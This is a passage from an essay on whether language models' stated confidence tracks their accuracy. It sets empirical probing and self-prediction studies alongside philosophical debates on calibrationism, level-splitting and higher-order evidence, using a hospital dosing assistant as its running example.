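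This argument holds only if token probabilities are a good measure of the model's evidence for its answer. That is plausible for the four models that answered directly, but much less so for the four reasoning models. For those, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven cases that allowed a comparison. Stated confidence still predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and question set, but the innocent explanation is harder to exclude for these models.

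Activations in Gemma 4 31B gave similar results. A probe on the activations just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while another probe on the same activations predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Adding a direction specific to stated confidence to the activations changed how often the model abstained.

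If the same holds for the dosing assistant, its stated confidence of 95% partly measures how firmly it will stand by the dose. That is still some evidence that the dose is right, since the models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in every combination. But the pharmacist would learn little by asking whether the assistant stands by the dose, because the 95% already reflects that.

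### Whether a model can detect its own errors better than another model can

A person can feel that a name is on the tip of her tongue, but an observer has no access to that feeling. Philosophers call this special access to one's own mind privileged access. If language models had privileged access to their own errors, their self-estimates would contain information that no outside judge could supply.

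Some evidence suggests that models have limited access to their own workings. In *Looking Inward* (2025), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as whether they would choose a short-term or a long-term option. A model predicted its own choices better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, but this advantage disappeared on more complex tasks. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. It could not have inferred the concept from the conversation, which contained no trace of it.

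Neither experiment tested whether an answer was correct. A model could accurately report that a dosing rule was active in its network even if the rule was false.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which exam questions each of them would answer correctly. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging Llama's answers, probably because it knew more about the subjects. When the answer was hidden, the two did about equally well, with Llama reaching 77.6% accuracy and Qwen 78.2%. Those figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Llama answers 78.3% of such questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done as well.

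Xiao and colleagues got a more convincing result with a predictor that did not rely on self-knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B on the recorded outcomes of eight models. Its AUROC was 0.265 higher than that of Llama3-70B's own confidence, although Llama3-70B is nearly nine times its size.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide a real advantage. In their tests, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so one model's activations can predict another's success simply because the same questions are hard for both. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and looked separately at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

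Across all questions, no model had a reliable advantage in predicting its own success. On the factual questions where two models differed, probes on a model's own activations predicted its success consistently better than probes on the other model's activations. There was no such advantage on mathematics questions, even where the models differed.

The advantage on factual questions was very small. Ashuach and colleagues report it as about 5% of the remaining distance to a perfect score. In a version of the test that added a 32-billion-parameter model, Gemma's advantage on trivia was 0.034 AUROC. The published figures imply scores of roughly 0.53 using Gemma's own activations and 0.50, which is chance, using the best rival's.

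The selection of questions may also favour the model's own probe. The test uses only questions where one model succeeds and the other fails, so a probe that has learned to treat the other model's success as a sign of this model's success will be wrong on all of them. However, the model's own probe had no advantage in mathematics, where the questions were selected in the same way, and this counts somewhat against the explanation.

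Calculating a dose requires remembering a rule and doing arithmetic. On this evidence, the assistant's own activations might be slightly better than another model's at indicating that its memory of the rule is unreliable. For its arithmetic errors, the other model's activations would be just as good a guide.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

The most detailed study of what a trained self-estimate measures is *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (September 2026). Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten small open-weight models to estimate their chance of success before answering a multiple-choice question. The five question sets covered general science, medicine and arithmetic, with four options per question in some sets and ten in others. Some topics, such as ophthalmology, appeared only in the test questions.

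For each question they computed two quantities from the probabilities that the untrained model gave to the options. Accuracy was the probability of the correct option. Output consistency was a measure of how concentrated the probabilities were:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. If a model gives each of four options 25%, its consistency is 0. If it gives one option 97% and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88. That is the same whether the favoured option is right, which makes the accuracy 0.97, or wrong, which makes it 0.01.

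Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy on the test questions, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it improved for every model on every set of questions. Training alone may not account for the whole increase, however, because the estimates were also obtained differently. The untrained models wrote a percentage, while a probe read the estimate from the trained models' activations.

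The average also overstates how closely the estimates tracked accuracy. On the medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was about right on questions it nearly always answered correctly, but it was also high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option and its accuracy was close to zero. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate of random guessing, although its actual accuracy on many questions was lower.

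The pattern reversed on arithmetic, where the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues suspected that the reversal came less from arithmetic itself than from how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test used multiplication by a single digit, and the models had trained on single-digit addition and subtraction and on harder multiplication. The medical test covered whole fields of medicine absent from training.

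As a check, every trained model was tested on all five sets. For models trained on arithmetic, confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. For models trained on science or medicine, it followed consistency on every set. Individual questions showed the same pattern: the further a question was in meaning from the training questions, the more confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy. Distance explained only part of the variation, with a correlation of 0.49 across the 38,581 test questions.

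Consistency tracking appeared early in training and worked on all the sets. Accuracy tracking came later and was mostly limited to questions like those the model had trained on. When the researchers moved the probe from the end of the network to the middle, consistency tracking remained but accuracy tracking largely disappeared.

Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to a first-person judgement, because the model judges how settled it is on an answer. They compare accuracy tracking to an observer's judgement, based on how the model performed on similar questions. The two differ, they argue, because a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and then nothing inside it distinguishes them. If a hospital trained the assistant on its past doses, the self-estimate might become accurate for familiar drugs, but for an unfamiliar drug it would probably still depend on how settled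 the assistant was on the dose.

Firmly held errors can be common. Cacioli drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B. All ten were right on 48.2% of the questions and all ten were wrong on 36.5%. The wrong answers to a question may have differed from one another, so comparing them might expose some of the errors. Cacioli reports that the number of answers matching the answer key separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. A model judging itself has no answer key, so it can only check how far its answers agree with each other.

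Most of these experiments used small models and short questions, often with the options supplied. The models that Yax and colleagues trained answered without reasoning, and those Miao and Ungar studied had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The results therefore can't show how well a current flagship model judges a long calculation. A model that writes out each step can find a mistake by repeating the step, but it can't do this when it recalls a fact in one go. Kumaran's reasoning models included the preview version of Gemini 3 Flash and answered some very hard questions in their own words, so the link between confidence and commitment has broader support than the other findings. Yax and colleagues' explanation for firmly held errors doesn't depend on model size, but larger models may hold fewer false beliefs. Only tests on drug doses can show how many they hold about that subject.

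### What a shared error costs

The effect on the dose example can be calculated. Suppose the hospital has the assistant check each dose and either approve it or flag it. Doses of this kind are right 70% of the time, and the check approves 95% of the right ones. If it catches a share c of the wrong ones, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an approved dose is right:

P(right | approved) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × (1 − c))

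Of 1,000 doses, 700 are right, and the check approves 665 of those. The share of approved doses that are right depends on how many of the 300 wrong doses the check also approves.

| Share of errors the check catches | Wrong doses approved | Chance that an approved dose is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 92% |
| 50% | 150 | 82% |
| 20% | 240 | 73% |
| 5% | 285 | 70% |

Approval from a check that catches 80% of errors substantially raises the probability that a dose is right. If the check catches only 20%, approval raises that probability by just three points, though the pharmacist sees the same approval on her screen. At 5%, the check approves right and wrong doses equally often, so its approval doesn't change the probability at all.

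The share of errors that a check catches depends on where the errors come from. Suppose half of the wrong doses are arithmetic slips and half come from rules the assistant has learned wrongly. A check that caught every slip but applied the same wrong rules would catch 50% of the errors, so an approved dose would have an 82% chance of being right. Improving the assistant's arithmetic could not raise that figure, because all 150 wrong doses it approves come from the rules.

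Both ends of the table have rough counterparts in experiments. In the agent test described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol gave less than 90% confidence to only four of its 26 wrong answers, so a hospital using that threshold would catch 15% of the errors. At the other end, Cacioli trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how many of its ten answers had been correct. On new trivia questions, it almost always stated either 5% or 95%. If 95% counts as approval, the model caught about 77% of its errors but approved only 78% of its right answers. The training also lowered its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%. This was an unplanned second attempt on one small model, after the planned version failed, so it needs repeating.

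A flag from a poor check is more informative than its approval. The check that catches 20% of errors flags 60 wrong doses and 35 right ones, so a flagged dose has a 63% chance of being wrong, up from 30% before the check. The pharmacist should therefore recheck any dose the assistant flags, even if she has reason to give its approvals little weight.

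## Lowering confidence to match expected reliability

According to calibrationism, the dosing assistant should treat its own answer like an instrument reading. If a gauge shows 50 and such readings are right 70% of the time, someone with no other information should be 70% confident that the true value is 50. Calibrationists hold that a conclusion reached through one's own reasoning deserves no more trust than a reading from an equally reliable instrument.

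### The thermometer and the bracketed calculation

The comparison to thermometers comes from White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*. Treating people as thermometers means using their beliefs as more or less reliable signs of the facts, and White asks whether a thinker should treat herself the same way. In *Respecting All The Evidence*, Sliwa and Horowitz state a rule that White considers but does not defend, which is that when someone concludes that p, her confidence in p should equal her prior expected reliability about p.

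Reliability here means a tendency to get things right, which can differ from the track record so far. A good thermometer tends to give accurate readings even if, by chance, it has rarely done so. Expected reliability is the average of the possible levels of reliability, weighted by their probabilities. If the assistant thinks its reliability on such doses is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, its expected reliability is 70%.

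This rule alone does not make anyone less confident. Schoenfield (2015, *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*) imagines a cocky pilot who accepts that pilots at this altitude reach the right conclusion only half the time, but argues that the calculations show enough fuel and so must be correct this time. This argument raises the pilot's estimate of their own reliability to match their confidence, which satisfies the rule.

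Calibrationists block this move with Christensen's Independence principle. Schoenfield defines calibrationism as that principle together with the idea that confidence should equal expected reliability. The assistant therefore sets aside, or brackets, its dose calculation when estimating its reliability. It may still use its track record, the type of drug and the fact that it was 95% confident. The estimate can't depend on whether the calculation was sound. If it could, a pilot whose calculations happened to be correct could ignore the warning about hypoxia.

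### Anton and Anna

Sliwa and Horowitz test White's rule on a dosing case. Anton, an anaesthetist, has to choose between doses A and B, and correctly concludes that his evidence supports B. Then Sam, the hospital's chef, tells him that he put reason-distorting mushrooms in his food, and that doctors in this state pick the right dose only 60% of the time. Neither man knows that the mushrooms were ordinary porcini. Under White's rule, Anton should be 60% confident in B. His colleague Anna has the same evidence and hears the same warning, but she has wrongly concluded that A is right. Under the rule, she should be 60% confident in A and would be no less rational than Anton, although only he read the evidence correctly.

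Sliwa and Horowitz replace the rule with Evidential Calibration. Under this new rule, when the evidence favours p, confidence in p should equal the expected reliability of one's educated guess that p. It applies to the answer the evidence really favours, so Anton and Anna should both be 60% confident in B.

In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Sherrilyn Roush objects that Anna has no way to follow this advice. Anna has misread the evidence, and Sam has told her how often doctors go wrong but not which dose is right. The dosing assistant would have the same problem if it had learned a wrong dosing rule. Evidential Calibration may be a fair standard for judging Anna's reasoning, but she can't use it to correct her mistake.

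Matching confidence to expected reliability also ignores how strong the evidence is. Under this approach, Anton should be 60% confident whether his evidence alone would justify 70% or 99%. Sliwa and Horowitz admit that this leaves first-order evidence with a rather small role, but they doubt that stronger evidence should always give more protection against doubts about one's reasoning. If it did, such doubts would have the least effect in mathematics, where a correct result has the strongest possible support. But people have good reason to distrust a long sum they did while exhausted.

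### Roush's rule

Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, starts from the confidence a thinker actually has. The thinker's calibration curve gives the objective probability y that a claim q is true when her confidence in q is x:

PR(q | P(q) = x) = y

P is the thinker's own confidence, PR is objective probability, and the upright bar means "given that". If 70% of the doses to which the assistant gives 95% confidence are right, its curve has the value 0.70 at x = 0.95. Roush's rule states how confident the thinker should be, given her confidence and her curve:

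P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

The derivation assumes that a rational thinker's degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability. It also assumes a generalised form of the Principal Principle, which says that confidence in a claim should match one's estimate of its chance of being true. For example, somebody who thinks a bent coin has a 70% chance of landing heads should be 70% confident in heads. The assistant knows that it is 95% confident in the dose, and that doses in which it is 95% confident have a 70% chance of being right, so it should be 70% confident. Conditionalization means adopting the confidence one previously had in a claim on the supposition that the new information was true. If the assistant also revises its beliefs this way, it should lower its confidence in the dose from 95% to 70%.

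The curve can have a different value at each level of confidence, and Roush's rule can raise confidence as well as lower it. One of the three models in the earlier table was right every time it gave 95% and wrong every time it gave 85%. If a long record confirmed that pattern, the rule would raise the 95% answers to nearly 100% and lower the 85% answers to nearly zero. The thinker's first-order reasoning still matters, because it determines which point on the curve applies. Anna could follow this rule too, since she only needs to know how confident she is and how often that level of confidence turns out to be right.

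The rule applies to the assistant's confidence before any correction. If the assistant has already lowered its figure to 70%, a pharmacist who remembers the assistant's record and lowers the figure again will trust the dose too little.

### When the reliability is uncertain

Roush accepts that nobody could collect enough evidence to be certain of a calibration curve. Her pilot knows even less. The altimeter shows that hypoxia is a risk, but not whether she has it or in which direction her sums would be wrong if she did. For such cases Roush takes a weighted average. When the thinker knows her own confidence x, it comes to:

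new confidence = x × R + m × (1 − R)

R is the probability that x is well calibrated, and m is the average chance that the claim is true if x is not well calibrated. Suppose the pilot was 99% sure of her fuel and half of all pilots at her altitude get hypoxia, so R is 0.5. If she has no idea how far off she might be, Roush sets m at 0.5. Her confidence should then be 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 74.5%. If the chance that she is off rises to 70%, her confidence should be about 65%. A pilot who started at 70% and faced a 50% chance of hypoxia would drop only to 60%.

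Schoenfield's pilot has to lower their confidence all the way to 50% because the warning in that case gives the share of conclusions that are right. Roush's figure is instead the share of pilots who are impaired, and an impaired pilot may still get the answer right.

Suppose the hospital has no record for the assistant, only a warning that a software update has spoiled dosing calculations in half the hospitals that installed it. With m at 0.5, the assistant's confidence should fall from 95% to 72.5%. But 0.5 is probably too high here, because a spoiled calculation can produce many different wrong doses, whereas the pilot either has enough fuel or doesn't. If a spoiled calculation is right only one time in ten, the assistant should be 52.5% confident. The choice of m changes the result by 20 percentage points, and the warning doesn't indicate which value to use.

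### Choosing the record

Even with a good record of its past answers, the assistant must choose which group of past cases, which statisticians call a reference class, to use when estimating its reliability. Suppose that, of the doses it gave with 95% confidence, 70% were right overall, including 90% of those for tablets and 50% of those for infusions. It has also calculated three infusions for newborn babies and got two right. If the next patient is a newborn who needs an infusion, the assistant's expected reliability could be 70%, 50% or 67%, depending on the reference class.

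Sliwa and Horowitz take the relevant situation to be the one Anton would describe without using his particular evidence or reasoning, such as reading this type of medical evidence under the influence of these mushrooms. They call stating this restriction precisely "a delicate job" and assume that someone can do it. The restriction does at least rule out the narrowest class, which contains only the present answer. The assistant's reliability in that class is either 0 or 100 percent, and it couldn't tell which without trusting the calculation it is supposed to set aside.

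The best reply is that anyone who predicts one case from others has this problem, including someone reading a thermometer. A sensible estimate is based on the narrow class when that class has a long record, and mostly on the broader class when the record is short. Three cases involving newborns are too few to move the assistant's estimate far from the 50% for infusions.

General knowledge about which answers are plausible should also affect the assistant's confidence. Roush imagines a dinner companion, as good at dividing bills as oneself, who says each share is $500. That figure is so unlikely, whoever gives it, that it provides almost no reason to doubt one's own. Similarly, if the assistant arrives at 50 times the usual dose, the answer isn't 70% likely to be right just because 70% of its ordinary answers are. The assistant sets aside its calculation when judging its reliability, but it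 may still use what it knows about normal doses.

### The cost of bracketing

Bracketing can still seem to throw away good evidence. Christensen raises this objection to his own view with a second story about Amelia. She reads in a note from a reliable friend that Karla has a May birthday if and only if Kayla doesn't, and that either Kayla has one or Layla and Lola both do. She correctly works out that Karla has a May birthday only if Layla has one, and then she sees the altimeter.

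Hypoxia gives her a reason to doubt her deduction but not the note. The two facts in the note entail the conclusion, so the laws of probability require her to be at least as confident in the conclusion as in the two facts together. If she heeds the warning by lowering her confidence in the conclusion while still trusting the note, she breaks those laws. Christensen accepts this. He thinks it is clearly more rational for her to lose confidence, but that the result is still rationally imperfect in some way. A thinker who can assess herself has to reason correctly and also allow for her likely errors, and he sees no guarantee that she can always do both.

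The assistant would be in the same position if it were certain of the patient's weight and the dosing rule but only 70% confident in the dose that follows from them by arithmetic. The conflict disappears if the assistant also doubts its memory of the rule, since it can then lower its confidence in the rule and the dose together. Roush's derivation doesn't cover the purely arithmetical case, because it assumes a thinker who obeys the laws of probability. Steel (2015) doesn't regard the loss of first-order evidence as a fault, and argues in his doctoral dissertation that people should go by the higher-order evidence alone.

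A result published by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1982 also seems to show that correcting one's confidence is incoherent. A forecaster who makes a series of predictions, learns each outcome and always obeys the laws of probability must be certain that her forecasts will prove well calibrated in the long run. She must therefore see any finite record of poor calibration as bad luck, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, she can't revise because of it without becoming incoherent. If the assistant gave 95% confidence to each of 200 doses, it should have expected about ten errors. If it made 60, it would apparently have to put that down to bad luck and carry on as before.

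Roush avoids this result by using separate functions for the thinker's confidence and the objective probability. The laws of probability don't determine how the two are related, so a thinker who is even slightly unsure of her own confidence or her calibration curve can coherently suspect a large gap between them. The Principal Principle then requires her to close the gap. Also, Dawid's theorem is about a forecaster who has used every past outcome to make her next forecast. A language model usually doesn't learn from each dose that a pharmacist marks wrong, so its 95% confidence doesn't reflect its record, and a correction would add the missing evidence.

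### Schoenfield's dilemma

Calibrationists have to say which claim a thinker should hold with confidence equal to their expected reliability. It could be the claim the thinker judges to be true, as in White's rule, or the claim the first-order evidence best supports, as in Evidential Calibration. Schoenfield argues that neither choice works.

White's choice makes it too easy for a belief to count as rational. Someone with an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins might see a coin land heads 100 times and conclude that tails is due. Her expected reliability is high when that inference is set aside, so her confidence in tails is rational under the rule. Calibrationists could restrict the rule to people who have positive evidence of their reliability, but people have plenty of such evidence for everyday reasoning. Calibrationists also cannot count bad records as evidence while dismissing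 good ones.

Defenders of the rule that confidence should match expected reliability could instead say that following it is necessary for rationality but not sufficient. Someone who has misread her evidence then has no rational option. If she gives her mistaken judgement the matching confidence, she is irrational because the evidence doesn't support it, and if she doesn't, she breaks the rule.

Evidential Calibration correctly faults the coin reasoner, but it gives strange results in other cases. Schoenfield describes a weather-watcher who concludes that tomorrow will be sunny. An oracle tells her that her evidence supports rain, and that her judgements about the weather are almost always wrong. Everything she knows now supports rain. But Evidential Calibration sets her confidence in the claim her evidence supports equal to her expected reliability, which is close to zero, so she should have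 almost no confidence that it will rain.

Schoenfield suggests that calibrationism was never a standard for rational belief states. She develops an alternative in a later paper, *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (2018), which compares policies by how accurate they can be expected to make a thinker. Aisha, another pilot, has first-order evidence that supports being 99% confident that she has enough fuel, but pilots at her altitude reach the right conclusion only half the time. She would be 99% confident under a steadfast policy, which follows the first-order evidence, and 50% confident under a calibrating policy.

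Accuracy-based theories usually ask how well a policy would do if the thinker conformed to it. By that test the steadfast policy wins easily. But a thinker can only make a plan and try to carry it out, and a pilot with hypoxia who plans to follow the evidence may follow a miscalculation instead. Schoenfield shows that calibrating wins when the question is which plan is best to make. The Brier score, on which lower is better, illustrates both comparisons:

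| Policy | Expected score if carried out perfectly | Expected score if the pilot is right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Steadfast: 99% confidence | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Calibrating: 50% confidence | 0.25 | 0.25 |

By the same calculation, correcting the dosing assistant's stated confidence improves its score. If 70% of its doses are right, stating 95% every time gives an average score of 0.27, while stating 70% gives 0.21, where lower is better.

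This is the most promising way out of the dilemma. The coin reasoner's plan to trust her judgement about coins was reasonable, but she carried it out badly, so one can approve of the plan without approving of the inference. The drawback is that calibrationism no longer settles what her evidence supports, so philosophers can still defend keeping the original belief. That drawback seems small for a hospital, because it has to choose a policy for an assistant that will sometimes miscalculate.

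### Who estimates the reliability

The best plan depends on how often the thinker will fail to carry it out, and someone has to estimate how often that will happen. Suppose the hospital has kept no record and asks the assistant how often it is right when it states 95% confidence. If the assistant answers 93%, Roush's rule lowers its confidence in the dose from 95% to 93%, although it is actually right only 70% of the time.

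The assistant's corrected confidence will be wrong by exactly as much as its estimate of its own reliability, however confident it was at the start. The correction therefore helps only if the assistant judges its reliability better than it judges its doses, which isn't a safe assumption. In the programming tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro's estimates of its chance of success before starting work were 77 points too high on average, so using them as its expected reliability would have left it almost certain of success.

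Bracketing the present calculation doesn't remove the problem, because an assistant that has learned a wrong dosing rule would also use that rule to judge its earlier doses. If it brackets its memory of dosing rules too, it may have no basis left for estimating its reliability, and any other faculty it turns to may be open to the same doubt.

A hospital that counts the assistant's errors itself can replace the assistant's estimate of its reliability with an observed rate, as in statistical recalibration. But if the assistant still chooses the reference class, overconfidence can distort the estimate again. For a newborn's infusion, an overconfident assistant might use its 70% accuracy across all doses instead of its 50% accuracy on infusions. To prevent this, the hospital would have to decide in advance which record applies to which doses and make the correction outside the model.

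## Keeping the answer while doubting the reasoning

A correction based on the assistant's record treats its good and bad calculations alike. Even if the assistant correctly calculated the dose from the patient's weight and the dosing rule, the correction cuts its confidence from 95% to 70%. Defenders of level-splitting object that the assistant's confidence in the dose should depend on the weight and the rule, while its opinion of its calculation should depend on the record.

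If the record leads the assistant to judge that its belief about the dose is unjustified, but it keeps the belief, it is in a state called epistemic akrasia, from the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement. Level-splitters have to show that a rational thinker can be in this state.

### The case for level-splitting

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, one of the view's main defenders, starts from a conflict between rules. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of her argument, the pilot Aisha has instrument readings that entail that she has enough fuel. She still has those readings after the altimeter gives her a warning, so her evidence still entails it. If rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails, Aisha must believe that she has enough fuel. If the warning also requires her to suspend judgement, she can't satisfy both requirements.

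One could add an exception to the rule for people who have reason to doubt their reasoning. Lasonen-Aarnio replies that a person can also have reason to doubt that she applied the longer rule correctly, so it would need an exception too, and so on. Ranking the rules leads to the same regress, because someone can doubt her grasp of the ranking. A single rule that covered every situation would be too complicated for anyone to follow. It would also have to be immune to such doubts, which raises the question of why the original rule can't be. She concludes that the warning doesn't weaken Aisha's support for her belief. Christensen, as the previous section explained, accepts that the rules conflict and still thinks Aisha should lose confidence.

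Timothy Williamson describes a case in which a mismatch between the levels seems harmless. Chloe looks at a clock with no markings, whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 20, but she can't see its position that precisely. Suppose that, wherever the hand is, a look at it justifies 50% confidence in the true position and 25% in each neighbouring one. Chloe should then be 50% confident that the hand is at 20. But she should also be 50% confident that it is at 19 or 21, in which case only 25% confidence in 20 would be justified. Averaging over these possibilities, she estimates the justified confidence in 20 at 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 25%, or 37.5%. So she has the confidence she should have, but she can work out that it may be too high and can't be too low. Some philosophers reject the case because they deny that anyone can rationally be unsure what her evidence is or what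 it supports.

### Odd inferences and bets

Sophie Horowitz objects that if akrasia were rational, absurd reasoning would be too. If the assistant is confident in its dose and also confident that its evidence doesn't support that dose, it can infer that its evidence about this patient is misleading. It could use the same reasoning to dismiss any warning about its calculations. Over many cases, it could use its own answers to give itself a perfect record, which is a form of bootstrapping.

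Horowitz argues that akrasia would also license unreasonable actions. An assistant that is 95% confident that its dose is correct should be willing to risk $15 to win $1 on it, for an average gain of 20 cents. An akratic assistant would take this bet while believing that its evidence probably didn't justify taking it.

Horowitz herself accepts akrasia in cases like the clock, where a thinker can predict that her evidence tends to point away from the truth. Horowitz doesn't think Aisha can predict this about her fuel readings. Brian Weatherson, another defender of level-splitting, argues that Horowitz's exception is too narrow, and so do John Hawthorne, Yoaav Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio.

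The dosing record makes Horowitz's objection harder to answer because the record shows whether the doses were right rather than whether the calculations were sound. A level-splitter can reply that the 70% frequency is only a default, and that the patient's weight and the dosing rule determine the correct dose in this case. But this reply works only if the assistant has calculated the dose correctly, and an assistant that had made a mistake would find it just as convincing.

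### Giving up the doubt instead

Akrasia could be irrational even if the belief is not at fault. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, points out that a ban on akrasia forbids holding two attitudes together but doesn't determine which one to give up. Calibrationists would have the assistant lower its confidence in the dose. Michael Titelbaum, who defends the right-reason view, would have a thinker with a well-supported belief give up the doubt.

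Titelbaum's argument is a dilemma. Suppose Aisha's evidence requires her to believe that she has enough fuel, but she could rationally judge that rationality forbids this belief. If she kept the belief, she would be akratic, and if she dropped it, she would violate the requirement. Titelbaum assumes that akrasia is never rational, so he concludes that the mistaken judgement can't have been rational either, and that "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". He allows that a rational person may be unsure which situation she is in, but not that she may be wrong about what rationality requires of her there.

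Critics find this dogmatic, since it would let Aisha fly a plane full of passengers over the Pacific with no loss of confidence. Declan Smithies accepts much of the view for an ideal thinker. But he argues that an ordinary pilot can't follow her evidence reliably enough to hold a well-founded belief that it supports her conclusion, so an akratic state is the best she can manage.

### Being unsure what is rational

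Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, argues against the assumption that akrasia is never rational. He starts with his own confidence in the paper's thesis. He is confident because he thinks he has good arguments for it, but he was just as confident of earlier theses and later found that he shouldn't have been. He therefore leaves open that he should be less confident of this one. Dorst calls a person modest if she is unsure whether her degree of confidence is the rational one.

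Some philosophers deny that modesty can be rational because they think people must be able to tell what rationality requires of them. Dorst answers with a case in which two judges have heard the same evidence, have the same training and have no other way to learn the truth. If one judge were certain how confident she should be, given the evidence, that the defendant is liable, she could learn nothing from her colleague's opinion. Yet it seems she should take some notice when he disagrees, so she must have been unsure what the evidence supported. Dorst believes that only someone with a view like Titelbaum's would deny this.

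He then works out what avoiding akrasia would mean for degrees of confidence. A person who suspects that her confidence is too low has a reason to raise it, and one who suspects it is too high has a reason to lower it. The two balance only if

C(q) = Σ t × C(P(q) = t)

where C(q) is her confidence in a claim q, P(q) is the confidence she ought to have, and the sum runs over its possible values t. In words, her confidence must equal her average estimate of the rational confidence.

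A modest person can fail this test by being rational. Suppose Selena and a friend share their evidence and exactly one of them is rational. Selena is 90% confident that she is the rational one, while her friend thinks the chances are even. If the friend is the rational one, then 50% is the right confidence to have that Selena is rational. But he thinks there is an even chance that her 90% is right, so his average estimate of the right figure is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50%, or 70%. His own confidence is 20 points below that estimate, even though it is exactly what rationality requires.

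Dorst uses a theorem by Dov Samet to show that the problem is general. Anyone who knows that she must satisfy the equation has to be certain that she shouldn't be modest. So if modesty can be rational, akrasia can be too.

Dorst defends only mild akrasia. He still thinks it irrational to be confident of a claim while being confident that one shouldn't be. His example is a pair of sycophants, Sybil and Phan, who are each 90% confident that the other is the rational one. If Sybil's confidence is rational, she should be 90% confident that Phan is rational and also 90% confident that the rational attitude is to be very confident that he isn't.

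Dorst also considers a weaker rule, which sets a person's confidence equal to their average estimate of what the first-order evidence supports. Someone who thinks there is a 75% chance that their arguments justify 80% confidence, and a 25% chance that they justify only 40%, should be 70% confident. The rule allows modesty, but it also permits the sycophants' attitudes, and Dorst thinks some other principle must rule those out. His argument therefore allows the assistant to be somewhat more confident than it estimates it should be, but it gives little support to an assistant that is 95% confident in a dose and thinks its calculation was probably worthless.

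### A justified belief and a bad disposition

Level-splitters still have to explain why Aisha seems reckless if she keeps her belief. Lasonen-Aarnio answers that the belief may be justified even though Aisha manifests a bad disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way across many situations. Lasonen-Aarnio judges a disposition by how often it leads to true belief or knowledge, compared with the other dispositions the person could have had. A pilot who keeps her conclusions whatever the altimeter shows will do worse than one who gives them up when the reading casts doubt on her reasoning, because such warnings are usually right.

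A pilot who ignored only the misleading warnings would do better than either. Lasonen-Aarnio holds that dispositions like this "are not normally humanly feasible". She compares them to a climber's disposition to double-check her equipment only when she has made a mistake, which would require the climber to respond to a mistake she hadn't noticed.

In practice, level-splitting is close to calibrationism, because on Lasonen-Aarnio's account the best general response to warnings is usually to heed them, even if that sometimes means dropping a justified belief.

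### A thousand warned conclusions

Agolli doubts that this limit on people also applies to AI agents. He imagines an agent that examines a software library and correctly concludes, by sound reasoning, that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but finds no specific error. The agent accepts that its conclusion is unjustified but still believes it. Agolli calls the part of the agent that makes this judgement its self-assessment. A designer could prevent such conflicts with a veto, a rule that withdraws every conclusion the self-assessment rejects.

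To test the veto, Agolli considers 1,000 conclusions that have each triggered a warning. The warnings are right nine times in ten, so 100 of the conclusions come from sound reasoning and the other 900 don't. Keeping a sound conclusion scores 1, keeping an unsound one scores −1, and giving one up scores 0. An agent therefore scores −800 if it keeps them all and 0 if it gives them all up. If these are the only options, Lasonen-Aarnio is right that the agent should heed the warnings.

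Suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the unsound ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 sound and 45 unsound ones and scores 50. The agent can't use this signal in its self-assessment, but it can use a separate check there, such as a rough test of the disputed step.

| Signal | Self-assessment's check | Sound | Unsound | Agent | Self-assessment |
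|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Passed | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Not passed | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Passed | 2 | 19 | Gives up | Approves |
| Absent | Not passed | 3 | 836 | Gives up | Rejects |

The self-assessment approves the 60 conclusions that pass its check, because 40 of them are sound, and rejects the other 940. It correctly approves 40 and correctly rejects 880, so it is right about 920 of the 1,000. But the agent keeps 101 of the conclusions that the self-assessment rejects, and 57 of those are sound. Giving the self-assessment a veto would remove all 101 and lower the agent's score from 50 to 37.

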